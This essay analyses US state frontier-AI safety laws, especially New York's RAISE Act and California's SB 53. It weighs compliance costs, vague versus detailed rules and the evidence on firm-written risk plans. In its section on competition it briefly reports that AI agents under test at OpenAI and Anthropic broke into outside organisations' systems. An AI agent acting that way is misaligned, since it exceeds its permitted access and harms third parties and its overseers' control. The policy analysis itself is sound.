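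A developer that uses its own model to test its next one may save thousands of hours, but the test will miss any blind spot the two models share. A regulator might reasonably want people or a rival's system to repeat part of the work, which would reduce the saving. Cheaper testing may also lead legislators to require more of it. Spending on compliance could then stay level even as each test became cheaper, and an analyst who had assumed that the requirements wouldn't change would have underestimated the cost.

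## The argument for rules aimed at risk instead of compliance

Cheaper compliance would not answer Rinehart's deeper complaint about the RAISE Act, which is that its duties would do little to prevent harm. His op-ed gives four reasons for preferring laws that reduce risk:

1. The model is the wrong place to act. The real danger lies in access to the materials for making weapons, and training a model to behave well does not stop a determined attacker.
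2. The best safeguards now sit outside the model. Leading companies are developing content filters, human oversight and real-time monitoring, so the market is ahead of the law.
3. Several duties duplicate one another. If a model has passed an audit, a separate test of whether its release is reasonable adds nothing, and a firm whose safety protocol works has no need to keep test records for five years.
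4. A single law covering transparency, employee protection, technical safety and liability risks putting compliance ahead of safety.

Rinehart offers no separate evidence that paperwork crowds out safety work, so his last point depends heavily on whether the duties really are redundant.

### Whether the model is the wrong place to act

For the claim about models, Rinehart relies on *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology. They argue that whether an output is dangerous usually depends on how someone will use it, which is information the model doesn't have. A phishing email, for example, is an ordinary email with a link or an attachment. The malicious part is in the linked page or attached file, which the attacker doesn't need to show the model. A model that never helped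 with phishing would have to refuse to write emails at all.

Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point about biological weapons. Most questions an attacker would ask are about synthetic biology in general, so a model could reliably avoid helping only by refusing all bioengineering questions. The hard steps are obtaining materials, growing the pathogen without killing it or infecting oneself, and spreading it. They conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly where attackers use a model's outputs. Against phishing, that means email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses.

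Rinehart calls this problem "model brittleness", but Narayanan and Kapoor treat brittleness as a separate problem. A model is brittle if users can easily trick it into breaking its own rules, and Narayanan and Kapoor think developers might be able to fix that. Their essay is about misuse that breaks no rule, which better training would not prevent. Their argument is therefore stronger than the one Rinehart attributes to them.

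It also supports less of his conclusion. The essay is mainly about misuse, and they say the argument applies less strongly to other failures, such as accidents. They also make exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. They had listed intimate images made without consent as another exception, but withdrew it after a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the person consented.

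They also don't oppose duties on developers. They want outsiders to lead red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system cause harm, because a developer has little reason to look for dangers it cannot fix. They would require anyone who hosts a model to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. But they consider the threshold of 10^26 training operations rather arbitrary.

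Cullen O'Keefe's short reply, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), argued that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the setting where people use it. This seems right, and it makes the dispute less important for the RAISE Act than it first appears. The act regulated developers, who both train the models and run the filters and monitoring that Rinehart praises. The bill as passed required technical and organisational measures that would "appropriately reduce" the risk, so a developer could rely on a filter to comply. But a filter works only while the developer controls the model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the filter, so the bill's safety protocol also had to address theft.

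Rinehart's point about materials covers only some of the harms in the bill. *RTFB*, Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the bill as passed, quotes a definition that included both weapons and serious crimes that a model commits with no meaningful human intervention. A cyberattack needs no chemical or biological precursors. For weapons, restricting materials is clearly worthwhile, but safeguards on models are useful too, because each can stop an attacker who gets past the other. A legislator choosing between them would need to know how much risk each removes for its cost, and Rinehart gives no figures for either.

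Models may also help people get the materials. In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, Bores describes an exercise in which MIT students without scientific training used chatbots to identify, in under an hour, viruses that could cause a pandemic and ways to acquire them. Finding out how to acquire a virus is very different from acquiring one, so the exercise shows only that the two kinds of control are connected.

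The bill also made some allowance for what developers cannot foresee. Harm caused by another person counted against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable, and a different design or better safeguards could reasonably have prevented the harm. A developer would have had a good defence if its model wrote an innocent-looking email that no reasonable safeguard could have caught.

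### What records, audits and incident reports are for

Outsiders need evidence to tell whether a firm's safety protocol is effective. Rinehart asks why a firm with an effective protocol should have to keep its test records for five years, but his question assumes the protocol is effective, which the records are meant to establish. The bill as passed required developers to keep records detailed enough for a third party to repeat their tests. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls this principle "trust but verify", though it takes no position on any particular bill.

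An audit and a reasonableness standard also test different things. Suppose a developer's protocol requires staff to ask a model 50 questions about biological weapons before release. If staff ask all 50 and record the answers, the developer will pass the audit even if 50 questions are far too few. A reasonableness standard tests whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Rinehart would be right about duplication if the auditor also had to judge that risk, but the audit in the March text only checked compliance.

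Food safety shows how much inspectors can depend on records. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) describes how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) checked the safety plans that fish processors had to write. Its inspectors came once a year and usually examined one product line. About half the time the line was not running, so they could review only the paperwork.

The same case shows why records are not enough. Coglianese and Lazer cite a critic who warned that food companies had little reason not to falsify their records, especially without protection for whistleblowers. A firm can also leave a hazard out of its plan if inspectors are unlikely to find it. Auditors provide another check, but an auditor the firm chooses and pays has some reason to be lenient. Illinois reduces that incentive by banning fees tied to the audit's result, but the auditor may still want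 to be hired again.

Incident reports can help officials notice a weakness before it causes a catastrophe. They are most useful when officials can compare them. The US Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat plant, yet they did not consistently identify repeat violations, partly because the department had no uniform criteria for identifying them. State officials may also fail to recognize repeated problems if developers describe similar failures in different terms.

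Rinehart's complaint does apply to documents that nobody uses. A quarterly summary that no official reads takes up staff time without reducing risk. The value of the paperwork these laws require therefore depends on what agencies do with it as well as on how the laws are written.

### Competition and voluntary safeguards

Rinehart says that the market is "already outpacing the regulatory framework", but Bores thinks competition leads companies to test less. In his example, one company tests a model for six months while a rival tests for three and launches first. The slower company loses customers, so it cuts its next round of testing to three months, and later rounds to two and then one. Neither company wants its model to cause harm, but each is worse off if it is the only one to be careful. Bores agrees that developers know the best safety practices better than regulators do. He wants enforcement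 so that companies can follow those practices without losing customers to less careful rivals.

Bores's model is New York's cybersecurity law. The state set requirements for financial firms in 2017 and extended data-security duties to other businesses in 2019. The attorney general has since won cases against companies that did not comply, and Wall Street firms did not leave. This is fair evidence that the rules were tolerable. But Bores gives no figures to show that the rules reduced breaches, or to support his claim that AI developers are already shortening their safety tests.

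His argument also fits the bill he was defending better than the act New York ended up with. To stop a race, a law has to set a minimum that every company must meet. The bill's safeguards duty and its ban on unreasonably risky releases set one, though vaguely. The final act lets each developer write its own framework, so a company under pressure can plan for one month of testing, publish the plan and follow it. Publication may embarrass the company into doing more, but the act sets no minimum testing period.

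In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents they were testing had broken into the systems of outside organisations, which suggests that leading developers' own practices are not yet sufficient. A duty to publish a framework might not have prevented the break-ins. But they didn't require a malicious user, so Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about misuse doesn't cover this kind of risk.

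Mowshowitz disputes the claim that the bill was burdensome. He reads it as a transparency law that would not impose substantial costs, even if the state enforced it as aggressively as possible. The bill largely let developers decide what to put in their safety protocols. An incident report needed only a date, the reason the event qualified and a short, plain description, which he thinks could fit in two sentences. He believes most of the companies already published similar protocols and would mainly have to add the tests they planned to run. He supported the bill but thought it insufficient on its own.

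He makes a good case that the paperwork was light, though he doesn't estimate the hours and leaves out the work of investigating an incident. He was also describing the bill as passed, while Rinehart described the March text.

One drawback of the flexibility Mowshowitz praises is that a developer could, as he jokes, publish a protocol saying that it runs no tests and expects everything to be fine. That would meet the filing requirement, but the attorney general could still sue on the ground that the safeguards were not "appropriate". On this reading, the bill was already close to the kind of law Rinehart wanted, which would judge a company by how well it reduced risk.

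### Why uncertain costs do not settle the choice

Suppose Rinehart is right that the cost of a compliance-focused rule is hard to predict. It still doesn't follow that a risk-focused rule is better. A legislator comparing the two should prefer the risk-focused rule if:

B_R − C_R > B_P − C_P

B is the harm, in dollars, that a rule is expected to prevent, and C is the rule's expected cost. The subscript R stands for the risk-focused rule and P for the procedural, or compliance-focused, rule. The comparison does not include the spread of the estimates of C_P. If a filing rule costs between $1 million and $3 million, and a risk-focused rule that prevents the same harm costs exactly $4 million, the filing rule is the better choice even if it costs $3 million.

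Rinehart therefore needs evidence that risk-focused rules prevent more harm per dollar or cost less, and his op-ed provides none. A legislator might also value predictability for its own sake, but that would count against a risk-focused rule with unclear requirements.

The benefit side is harder to estimate than the cost. If a rule lowers the yearly chance of a disaster from p₀ to p₁, and the disaster would cost L, the expected benefit each year is:

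B = (p₀ − p₁) × L

If five developers each spent $815,000 in a year, the highest figure given for the cost of the chatbots' first-year hours, the total would be about $4.1 million. The rule would cover this cost if it lowered the yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster by about 0.4 percentage points, for example from 1 per cent to 0.6 per cent. The reduction would have to be larger if the rule also delayed or blocked releases.

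Nobody could confirm such a reduction by waiting. The probability of a decade without a disaster is about 90 per cent if the yearly chance is 1 per cent, and about 94 per cent if it is 0.6 per cent. Because ten quiet years are likely in both cases, the legislator would learn very little from them about whether the rule worked.

### What a regulator has to measure

The same difficulty affects the choice of rule. Coglianese and Lazer divide a firm's work into planning, acting and output, and classify rules by the stage they regulate. A rule that specifies a technology or a procedure governs the acting stage. A rule aimed at risk usually takes one of the forms below. The last one, liability, works through courts after the harm has happened.

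| Form of rule | What the law settles | What officials or courts must measure | Main difficulty for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome limit | The highest acceptable level of harm or risk | The harm, or something closely related to it | Catastrophes are too rare to count, and tests for dangerous abilities are immature |
| Firm-written risk plan | What the plan must cover and, usually, that the firm must follow it | The quality of the plan and whether the firm follows it | The firm knows much more about its risks than officials do |
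| Liability for harm | Who pays after something goes wrong | The size and cause of the harm and, often, whether the firm took reasonable care | A firm cannot pay for damage far beyond its assets |

An outcome limit lets firms choose the cheapest way to meet it, and it works well where officials can measure the result. A workplace regulator, for example, can cap exposure to a chemical and then test the air. Outcome limits work less well for chemical accidents, because these are already rare and no laboratory test can show whether a plant handles its chemicals safely. Frontier AI has the same problem. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) accept that regulators could give an AI braking system the same performance test as any other brake, but they think such tests are much harder to apply to a general-purpose model because people use it for so many different things.

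Coglianese and Lazer call rules that require a firm to write its own plan "management-based regulation". Under the American food rules, a company lists what could go wrong at each stage of production and finds the points where it can control those hazards. It sets a limit for each point, decides how to monitor it and what to do if production exceeds the limit, and keeps records. The government says what the plan must contain, but the company chooses the limits and the methods.

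They think this approach suits industries in which harm is hard to measure and firms differ from one another or change quickly. Frontier developers are few and fairly similar, so differences between them are a weak reason for using it, and the speed of change is a better one. Coglianese and Crum warn that fixed rules can also fail to prevent the harm they target. If a law bans developers from using racial variables, for instance, a model may still learn to discriminate by race through postcodes.

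California's SB 53, under which developers write their own frameworks, is mainly a law of this kind. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that the law currently covers five to eight companies. It goes further than the Massachusetts rules on toxic chemicals, which require a firm to write a plan but not to carry it out, and which keep the plan confidential.

But SB 53 does not set a maximum level of risk. A developer can comply by publishing a weak framework that covers the required subjects and then following it, so the law aims at risk without requiring any particular reduction. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) scored the law against ten principles for governing AI, including safety and accountability. It found only partial or vague alignment and called the regime "foundational but limited".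 New York's final act has the same basic form as SB 53.

A rule based on firm-written plans requires paperwork, because officials need to read the plan and then see records of what the firm did. If such rules are the most practical way to regulate catastrophic risk, Rinehart draws too sharp a contrast between reducing risk and complying with paperwork.

Liability needs the least preparation by officials, because nobody has to set a limit or review a plan in advance. But a developer worth $2 billion has no more to lose from a $200 billion disaster than from a $2 billion one, so liability gives it too little reason to prevent the larger one. Coglianese and Lazer note that liability is sometimes inadequate by itself. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers should bear some of the cost of misuse, but say nobody yet understands well how to divide the responsibility. The RAISE Act as passed was not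 a liability law, since it gave victims no right to sue and its fines did not rise with the damage.

### How firm-written plans have worked

The best evidence on plans that firms write themselves comes from food, chemicals and pollution, and it is mildly encouraging. After the Department of Agriculture began requiring plans from meat and poultry plants in the late 1990s, the share of the department's samples that contained salmonella fell by roughly 10 to 60 per cent, depending on the product. Illnesses from seven major food-borne bacteria fell by 23 per cent between 1996 and 2001. Damage claims in the chemical industry fell by 40 per cent between 1987 and 1997, and toxic emissions in Massachusetts fell by 87 per cent, more than the national average.

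None of these figures isolates the effect of the rules, as Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge. Many other New England states did better than average on toxic emissions without a comparable programme. The chemical figures are even weaker evidence, because the federal rule on managing chemical hazards dates from 1992, halfway through the period. Coglianese and Nash conclude in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that such strategies can help but are unlikely to produce results large or reliable enough to be society's main approach to environmental protection.

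Compliance with the food rules was poor. The Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001 and found significant violations at 44, mostly because the plants had not fully analysed their hazards. Three years into the FDA's programme, most fish processors still had plans that broke its rules. Many meat inspectors could check whether a plant was following its plan but could not judge whether the plan was sound. The two largest inspection offices said reviewing every plan could take up to five more years.

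A state with fewer than ten frontier developers could read all their frameworks in weeks. It would still struggle to find staff who can tell whether a safeguard against misuse or loss of control is adequate.

### "From Principles to Rules" and what followed

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), written before any of the state laws passed, places rules on a spectrum from specific rules, such as a speed limit of 70 miles per hour, to principles, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. For frontier AI, it recommends choosing the level of detail separately for each duty, according to how well people understand the risk, whether anyone knows what behaviour would reduce it, how much legal certainty matters and how far the firm's interests match the public's.

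They applied these questions to nine safety practices that the British government had listed in 2023. They concluded that duties to report information could already be quite specific, because officials knew roughly what to ask for and developers had reasons to withhold it. Security rules should fall between specific and general. Rules on testing models and on company safety policies should stay general, because experts disagreed about which safeguards were adequate and best practices for tests did not yet exist.

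Schuett and colleagues therefore recommended starting mostly with principles, such as a duty to reduce risk to an acceptable level, and adding detail later. They made this depend on close supervision by regulators, who would need investigative powers and wide discretion, and might even need permanent staff in developers' offices. Before releasing a system, a developer might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough.

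Their advice depends on several assumptions. They take the risks to be poorly understood and the safety practices immature. They think developers are best placed to improve those practices and rich enough to cope with legal uncertainty, but have interests that conflict with the public's. They also think regulators lack expertise and information, but can judge a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules. The meat inspectors' experience casts some doubt on whether judging a plan is much easier than writing a rule.

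Schuett and colleagues say that more specific rules might be better if legal certainty were a key aim. Rinehart treats unpredictable costs as a serious defect, which by their reasoning would favour more detailed requirements, but he also wants rules aimed at risk, which points towards general principles. He could still defend those principles by arguing that they would prevent more harm, but he would then have to accept some of the unpredictability he objects to.

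The state laws have roughly the level of detail that Schuett and colleagues recommended. They set exact reporting deadlines but leave the content of a safety framework mostly to the developer. But SB 53 and New York's final act contain no general duty to keep risk acceptably low, and they provide for lighter supervision than the paper called for. Earlier drafts of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general update the law's definitions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, but the final law leaves that to the legislature. New York gave its new office power to add reporting requirements, and Illinois will require audits from 2028, so both states are somewhat closer to the paper's design. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills with foreign and voluntary rules up to June 2026, finds that governments still disagree on key definitions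 and on whom the laws should cover.

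## The hidden costs of vague rules

A vague rule can cost firms more than a list of procedures, even when its estimated burden is lower. A one-line duty to keep risk "reasonable" creates no forms, but each firm it covers has to work out what it means. A frontier developer will pay lawyers for opinions, run tests it may not need in case a court expects them, and hold back a finished model while its executives decide whether to release it. If something later goes wrong, a judge will assess those decisions already knowing how they turned out. Estimates of burden hours include hardly any of this.

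### Settling a duty before or after the fact

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes rules, whose content is set before people act, from standards, or vague rules, whose content is set afterwards. A rule costs more to write because the lawmaker has to study the problem first. A standard costs more to use because each firm has to predict how a court will read it, and the court then has to decide.

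Writing the details in advance is therefore cheaper if:

n × s > R

R is the extra cost of working out the details beforehand, n is the number of decisions the rule will govern before it goes out of date, and s is the saving on each decision.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a state would spend $2 million to work out which safety tests are enough, and that a rule listing them would save a developer $50,000 in legal advice on each release. If five developers each release six models a year, they save a total of $1.5 million a year, and the detailed rule pays for itself in 16 months. But if new kinds of model make the list obsolete within a year, the state will have spent $2 million to save developers at most $1.5 million, and a vague rule would have been cheaper.

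The cost of a vague rule depends on how often firms have to decide what to do under it, which is far more often than courts will hear a case. Frontier AI laws cover few firms, but those firms make many decisions under them.

Kaplow also distinguishes when a law's content is decided from how complex the law is. Drivers know a simple speed limit in advance, but they would have to guess how a judge would apply a complicated list of twelve factors. Adding pages to an AI law will make its costs more predictable only if those pages settle what the law requires.

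His framework assumes that compliance costs are publicly known, but in this case they are not. A state that wanted to write detailed rules would have to pay to learn these costs or take the developers' word for them.

### Too much precaution or too little

Calfee and Craswell found that uncertainty about a legal duty can lead a firm to take either too much precaution or too little, in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985), a working paper for the Federal Trade Commission. They later published their work on the subject as *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986).

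In their model, a firm chooses how much risk, x, to impose on other people. L(x) is the harm it can expect to cause, and F(x) is the probability that a court will find x too high. The best level of risk for society as a whole is x*. If a liable firm has to pay for all the harm, its gain from taking slightly more risk than x* is:

[1 − F(x*)] L′(x*) − F′(x*) L(x*)

The prime marks denote how fast each quantity rises as x rises. The first part of the formula is the extra harm that the firm expects never to pay for, because a court may not hold it liable. This encourages too little precaution. The second part encourages too much precaution, because more risk also makes the firm more likely to have to pay for the whole harm, including harm it would have caused at a lawful level of risk. The firm is too cautious if the second part is larger.

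It can be larger even if courts are as likely to be too strict as too lenient, so unbiased errors do not cancel out. If the damages rule makes a liable firm pay only for the harm beyond what the law allowed, the second part disappears, and uncertainty can only cause too little precaution.

The RAISE Act's fines did not rise with the damage, so a fixed fine resembles them more closely. Suppose the law requires 1,000 hours of compliance work, each hour costs $100, and a firm that does too little pays a $150,000 fine. The table shows the firm's expected cost if it knows the requirement, and if it knows only that the requirement is equally likely to be anywhere in a range centred on 1,000 hours. The cheapest choice in each column is in bold.

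| Hours worked | Requirement known to be 1,000 | Anywhere from 600 to 1,400 | Anywhere from 200 to 1,800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $150,000 | $150,000 | **$150,000** |
| 1,000 | **$100,000** | $175,000 | $175,000 |
| 1,400 | $140,000 | **$140,000** | $177,500 |
| 1,800 | $180,000 | $180,000 | $180,000 |

With the narrower range, each hour between 600 and 1,400 lowers the chance of a fine by 1 in 800. That saves an expected $187.50 and the hour costs $100, so the firm keeps working to the top of the range. With the wider range, each hour lowers the chance by 1 in 1,600, which saves an expected $93.75. That is less than the hour costs, so the firm does nothing and accepts the fine.

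The firm switches when the range is 500 to 1,500 hours, where working 1,500 hours and doing nothing both cost $150,000. At that point, a small increase in vagueness turns a very careful firm into a careless one. A higher fine doesn't solve the problem either. If the fine rose above $180,000, the firm facing the wider range would go from working no hours to working 1,800, and no fine would make it choose 1,000.

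These jumps are abrupt because every value in the range is equally likely. If values near 1,000 were more likely, the firm might choose a level in between. Calfee and Craswell also assume that firms care only about average cost, but a firm that fears the worst outcome would do more.

Uncertainty raises the firm's expected cost from $100,000 to $140,000 in one case and $150,000 in the other. The firm would therefore prefer a clear rule requiring 1,300 hours to a vague one that requires 1,000 on average. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, make a similar point about large corporations, which lobby agencies to clarify vague standards and will accept less favourable rules if they are clear.

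### "Appropriately reduce" and "unreasonable risk"

The RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 raised this problem with two duties that lawmakers later removed. A developer's safety protocol had to "appropriately reduce the risk" of critical harm, and the developer could not release a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of it. The bill defined critical harm precisely, but it left open how likely the harm could be before a release became unlawful and how much a developer had to spend to make it less likely.

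Suppose a developer's tests suggest a 1-in-10,000 chance each year that its model will contribute to a $1 billion attack. The expected loss is $100,000 a year. One judge might require only the safeguards that cost less than the expected loss they prevent, while another might think the developer should remove any avoidable chance of a mass killing. Both readings are consistent with the word "unreasonable", and the difference between them could amount to months of testing.

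In the Disruptive Competition Project's *AI Safety or Innovation Freeze* (2025), the law professor Martin Ebers objected that the bill gave no criteria for an appropriate safeguard. He would accept more specific duties, such as red teaming and filtering prompts that ask for help with bombs. The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open-source AI, called the "unreasonable risk" standard subjective. It warned of "extreme legal uncertainty" for developers who publish their models' weights, because they can't predict or control how other people use the models.

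Ebers is right about the missing criteria. The AI Alliance has a point about control, since a developer can't add a filter to a copy of its model on someone else's computer. But the Alliance overstates the risk when it says developers would be liable for conduct they could not predict, because the bill covered other people's actions only if those actions were reasonably foreseeable.

That limit may itself have weakened firms' incentive to take care. Calfee and Craswell found that a defence based on the victim's carelessness has this effect, because it lowers the chance of liability however the firm behaves. A defence based on an attacker's unforeseeable conduct would probably do the same.

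Other opponents were more worried about paperwork. The American Innovators Network's *Protect New York's Tech Economy* warned of extensive documentation, reporting and external review, although the bill as passed no longer required an audit. It also objected that the bill duplicated safeguards many developers already had. If so, complying with the bill would have cost less than the campaign suggested.

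The bill's maximum fine for a first violation was $10 million, which could have led developers to overuse some precautions and underuse others. A hundred hours of legal review at $290 an hour costs $29,000, so it pays for itself if it lowers the chance of the fine by 0.3 percentage points. Delay is much more expensive. In the earlier example, a one-week delay postponed about $9.6 million of revenue. If only a tenth of that were lost permanently, another week of testing would have to lower the chance of the fine by nearly 10 percentage points to pay for itself. A developer that considered only the fine might therefore pay for extensive legal review but not delay the release for more testing.

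As Mowshowitz notes, the attorney general could ask a court for an injunction as well as fines. An order to withdraw a leading model could cost far more than $10 million, so this threat would also have encouraged developers to be cautious about releases. Their level of caution would have depended on how they expected a judge to read "unreasonable".

The clauses closest to the risk-focused law Rinehart wanted were therefore the hardest to price, much harder than the duties to file and publish, which he considered theatre.

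### What happened with Sarbanes-Oxley section 404

The costs of an unclear duty are easier to see in American accounting law, because companies have reported what they spent. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404(a) requires a public company's managers to assess its internal controls over financial reporting, which are the checks meant to keep its accounts accurate. Section 404(b) requires an independent auditor to give an opinion on those controls.

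The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates public companies, had to write the detailed rules. The SEC (2003) estimated the annual cost at $91,000 per company, or $1.24 billion in all. It expected many companies to spend more in the first year and less later. According to the magazine CFO, the SEC assumed 383 hours of work per company and left out the additional fees that auditors would charge.

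Some large companies expected to need more than 6,000 hours, nearly 16 times the SEC's average. That figure comes from an informal survey of 83 members of Financial Executives International, a professional association, reported in Investment Executive's *SEC initiates financial-reporting mandate*. The companies surveyed had average revenue of $3.3 billion, so they were hardly typical.

The SEC made its estimate before anyone knew what auditors would have to check. It postponed the start for larger companies to financial years ending on or after 15 June 2004, partly to give a new audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, time to consider a standard. The board issued one in 2004, and an appendix explaining its reasoning had at least 130 numbered paragraphs.

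This detail did not settle how much checking was enough. The SEC's *Staff Statement on Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2005) responded to problems that had arisen in practice, but the SEC did not publish a full method for managers until 2007. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, thought auditors were overzealous because any decision might later lead to a lawsuit. This resembles the excess precaution in Calfee and Craswell's model, except that auditors could charge their clients for the extra work.

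Economists at the SEC (2009) later surveyed companies about their costs. Companies that complied with both parts of section 404 reported an average of $2.87 million for the year before the 2007 reforms, about 32 times the SEC's original estimate. That ratio overstates the SEC's error because the $2.87 million includes an average of $821,000 in audit fees, which the estimate left out. The survey figure also comes mostly from companies with more than $75 million of publicly held shares, whereas the estimate was an average across about 13,600 companies of all sizes.

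A fairer comparison uses companies that had to produce only the managers' assessment. Their average cost before the reforms was $425,000, nearly five times the SEC's estimate of $91,000, which was also an average. Their median cost was $111,000, much closer to the estimate. The comparison is still rough, because these companies had started work before the SEC postponed their deadline and may not have been typical.

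Vagueness can't explain the whole gap. Federal law already required companies to maintain effective controls, and the SEC's economists point out that section 404 may have made some companies pay for work they had neglected. Whether that counts as a cost of section 404 depends on whether the baseline is what the law already required or what companies were actually doing. The same question would arise under an AI law for a developer that has published a safety framework but never properly followed it.

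### The risk-based revision of 2007

In June 2007 the SEC told managers how they could carry out the assessment. *Commission Guidance Regarding Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2007) describes a "top-down, risk-based evaluation". The guidance was a safe harbour, meaning that following it was one way to satisfy the rule. The SEC also approved a new audit standard, Auditing Standard No. 5.

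The 2009 survey compared costs per company in the years before and after these reforms:

| Companies and cost | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts of section 404, average total | $2.87 million | $2.33 million | −19% |
| Both parts, median total | $1.19 million | $1.04 million | −13% |
| Both parts, average audit fee for internal controls | $821,000 | $652,000 | −21% |
| Both parts, average fees to other outside firms | $438,000 | $311,000 | −29% |
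| Both parts, under $75 million of public shares, average total | $769,000 | $690,000 | −10%, not significant |
| Managers' assessment only, average total | $425,000 | $336,000 | −21%, not significant |
| Managers' assessment only, median total | $111,000 | $162,000 | +46% |

Costs also fall as companies gain experience, so the reforms can't explain all of the 19 per cent fall. The survey partly controls for this by comparing companies at the same stage. Companies in their second year of the audit requirement paid significantly less after the reforms than second-year companies had paid before, but the average cost for first-year companies did not fall significantly. The reforms probably saved money, but mainly for larger companies that had already been through the process.

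These figures depend on companies' own accounts of their spending. The economists could check the audit fees against official filings, but not the staff hours, which they valued at $121 each. About 35 per cent of the companies they invited responded, and they found no sign that the respondents were unrepresentative.

Lower costs don't seem to have made the checks less useful. SEC staff interviewed 30 lenders, analysts and other people who rely on company accounts, and most thought the benefits of section 404 had not changed much over time. The survey also suggests that companies of different sizes had begun to comply in more similar ways, as one would expect if they were guessing less. Cooley's *SEC Study of SOX 404(b) and Issuers with Public Float*, a law firm's summary of a later SEC study, reports that the reforms reduced the burden on companies with $75 million to $250 million of public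 shares. However, the SEC based part of that study on the 2009 survey, so the two are not fully independent.

Rinehart could cite section 404 in his favour, since costs fell after the SEC told companies to concentrate on the biggest risks. But in the same reform the SEC also told them what would count as compliance, and the survey can't separate the two effects. The SEC also meant something narrower by "risk-based" than a duty to keep risk reasonable. Its guidance helped managers decide which controls to examine, but did not set an acceptable chance of false accounts.

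### Whether vagueness wears off

One reply to the objection is that vague rules become clearer as regulators issue guidance and courts decide cases. Section 404 supports this, but the SEC took four years after its first rules to issue guidance for managers, even with thousands of companies complying every year. A ban on unreasonably risky AI models would have produced far fewer cases. Only the attorney general could have sued, there were only a handful of developers to sue, and a settlement would have left the meaning of "unreasonable" undecided. Safety practices also change so fast that a ruling about one generation of models might offer little guidance on the next.

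Compliance doesn't always improve as a law becomes more familiar. *Probabilistic Compliance*, an article in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, argues that the market for legal advice tends to reduce compliance over time. It suggests that a regulator can counter this by clarifying the law or by repeating that it remains ambiguous. The article also finds that firms tend to take more compliant positions when they are less uncertain, which is a reason to prefer clarifying the law.

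Defenders of vague rules can also point out that detailed rules need interpretation. The RAISE Act's dollar thresholds were among its most precise provisions, yet people read them very differently. The AI Alliance said the bill covered developers who spent more than $5 million on computing for a frontier model or a smaller model derived from one. The American Innovators Network claimed that it would eventually cover every start-up, because the $100 million threshold counted spending over a company's whole life. Mowshowitz read it as covering only developers that had spent a combined $100 million on training, which he took to mean a handful of companies. Some of this disagreement was campaigning, but people can still dispute a law's scope when it sets a numerical threshold.

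Detailed rules are also easier to evade. If a law lists 50 questions a model must refuse, a developer can train the model to refuse only those 50. A duty to reduce risk "appropriately" would also cover questions that aren't on the list. Even an honest firm will stop after 1,000 hours of testing if that is all the law requires, although another 100 might prevent a serious accident. Some vagueness may therefore be worth its cost where officials don't know which precautions matter most.

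The best counterargument is that frontier AI has only a few large developers, and they can ask the regulator what it expects. Five developers can meet with officials in a way that 13,600 public companies could not, and one answer may save all five from buying separate legal opinions. But an informal answer may not bind a court, and a private one won't help rivals who don't hear it. The regulator would also get most of its technical advice from the companies with the most to gain from a lenient reading.

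## Drafting a rule when its costs are uncertain

Legislators rarely have a precise cost estimate when they vote, and they often don't need one. The uncertainty matters only if they should vote differently at the lowest plausible cost than at the highest.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose a frontier AI law covers six companies, in line with Brookings' estimate that SB 53 covers five to eight. The chatbots' first-year estimates for the RAISE Act range from about $60,000 to $1.11 million per company, so six companies would together spend between $0.36 million and $6.7 million a year. If the law guards against a disaster that would cost $1 billion, it pays for itself by cutting the yearly probability of that disaster by 0.04 percentage points at the lower cost, or 0.67 points at the higher cost.

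A legislator who expects a cut of 0.8 points should support the law at either cost, while one who expects a cut of 0.01 points should oppose it. Only legislators between these two need a better estimate of the hours. Suppose one of them expects a cut of 0.3 points, worth $3 million a year, and thinks every cost in the range is equally likely. The average cost is about $3.5 million, so she votes no. If she could learn the true cost first, there is a 42 per cent chance that it would be below $3 million and she would vote yes, for an average net benefit of $1.3 million. Knowing the exact cost is therefore worth about $550,000 a year, enough to pay for a careful survey of compliance staff.

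Delayed releases can cost companies far more than the hours they spend on compliance. Suppose the law makes each company hold back one product for four weeks, the product earns $500 million a year, and a tenth of the postponed revenue never comes back. The six companies would together lose $23 million, about three and a half times the highest estimate for their hours. The law would then have to cut the probability by 2.3 to 3.0 percentage points. If each product earned $5 billion a year, the law would have to cut it by more than 23 points, which is possible only if the yearly probability was at least that high to begin with.

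The four-week delay is an assumption, and probably a pessimistic one for the three state laws, since none of them now bans a release. Lost revenue also overstates the loss to society, because the developer saves the cost of serving those customers and some of them buy from a rival. Some delays would also happen without a statute. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. Both restrictions ended within weeks, after informal negotiations. A clear statute that replaced such interventions might reduce delay.

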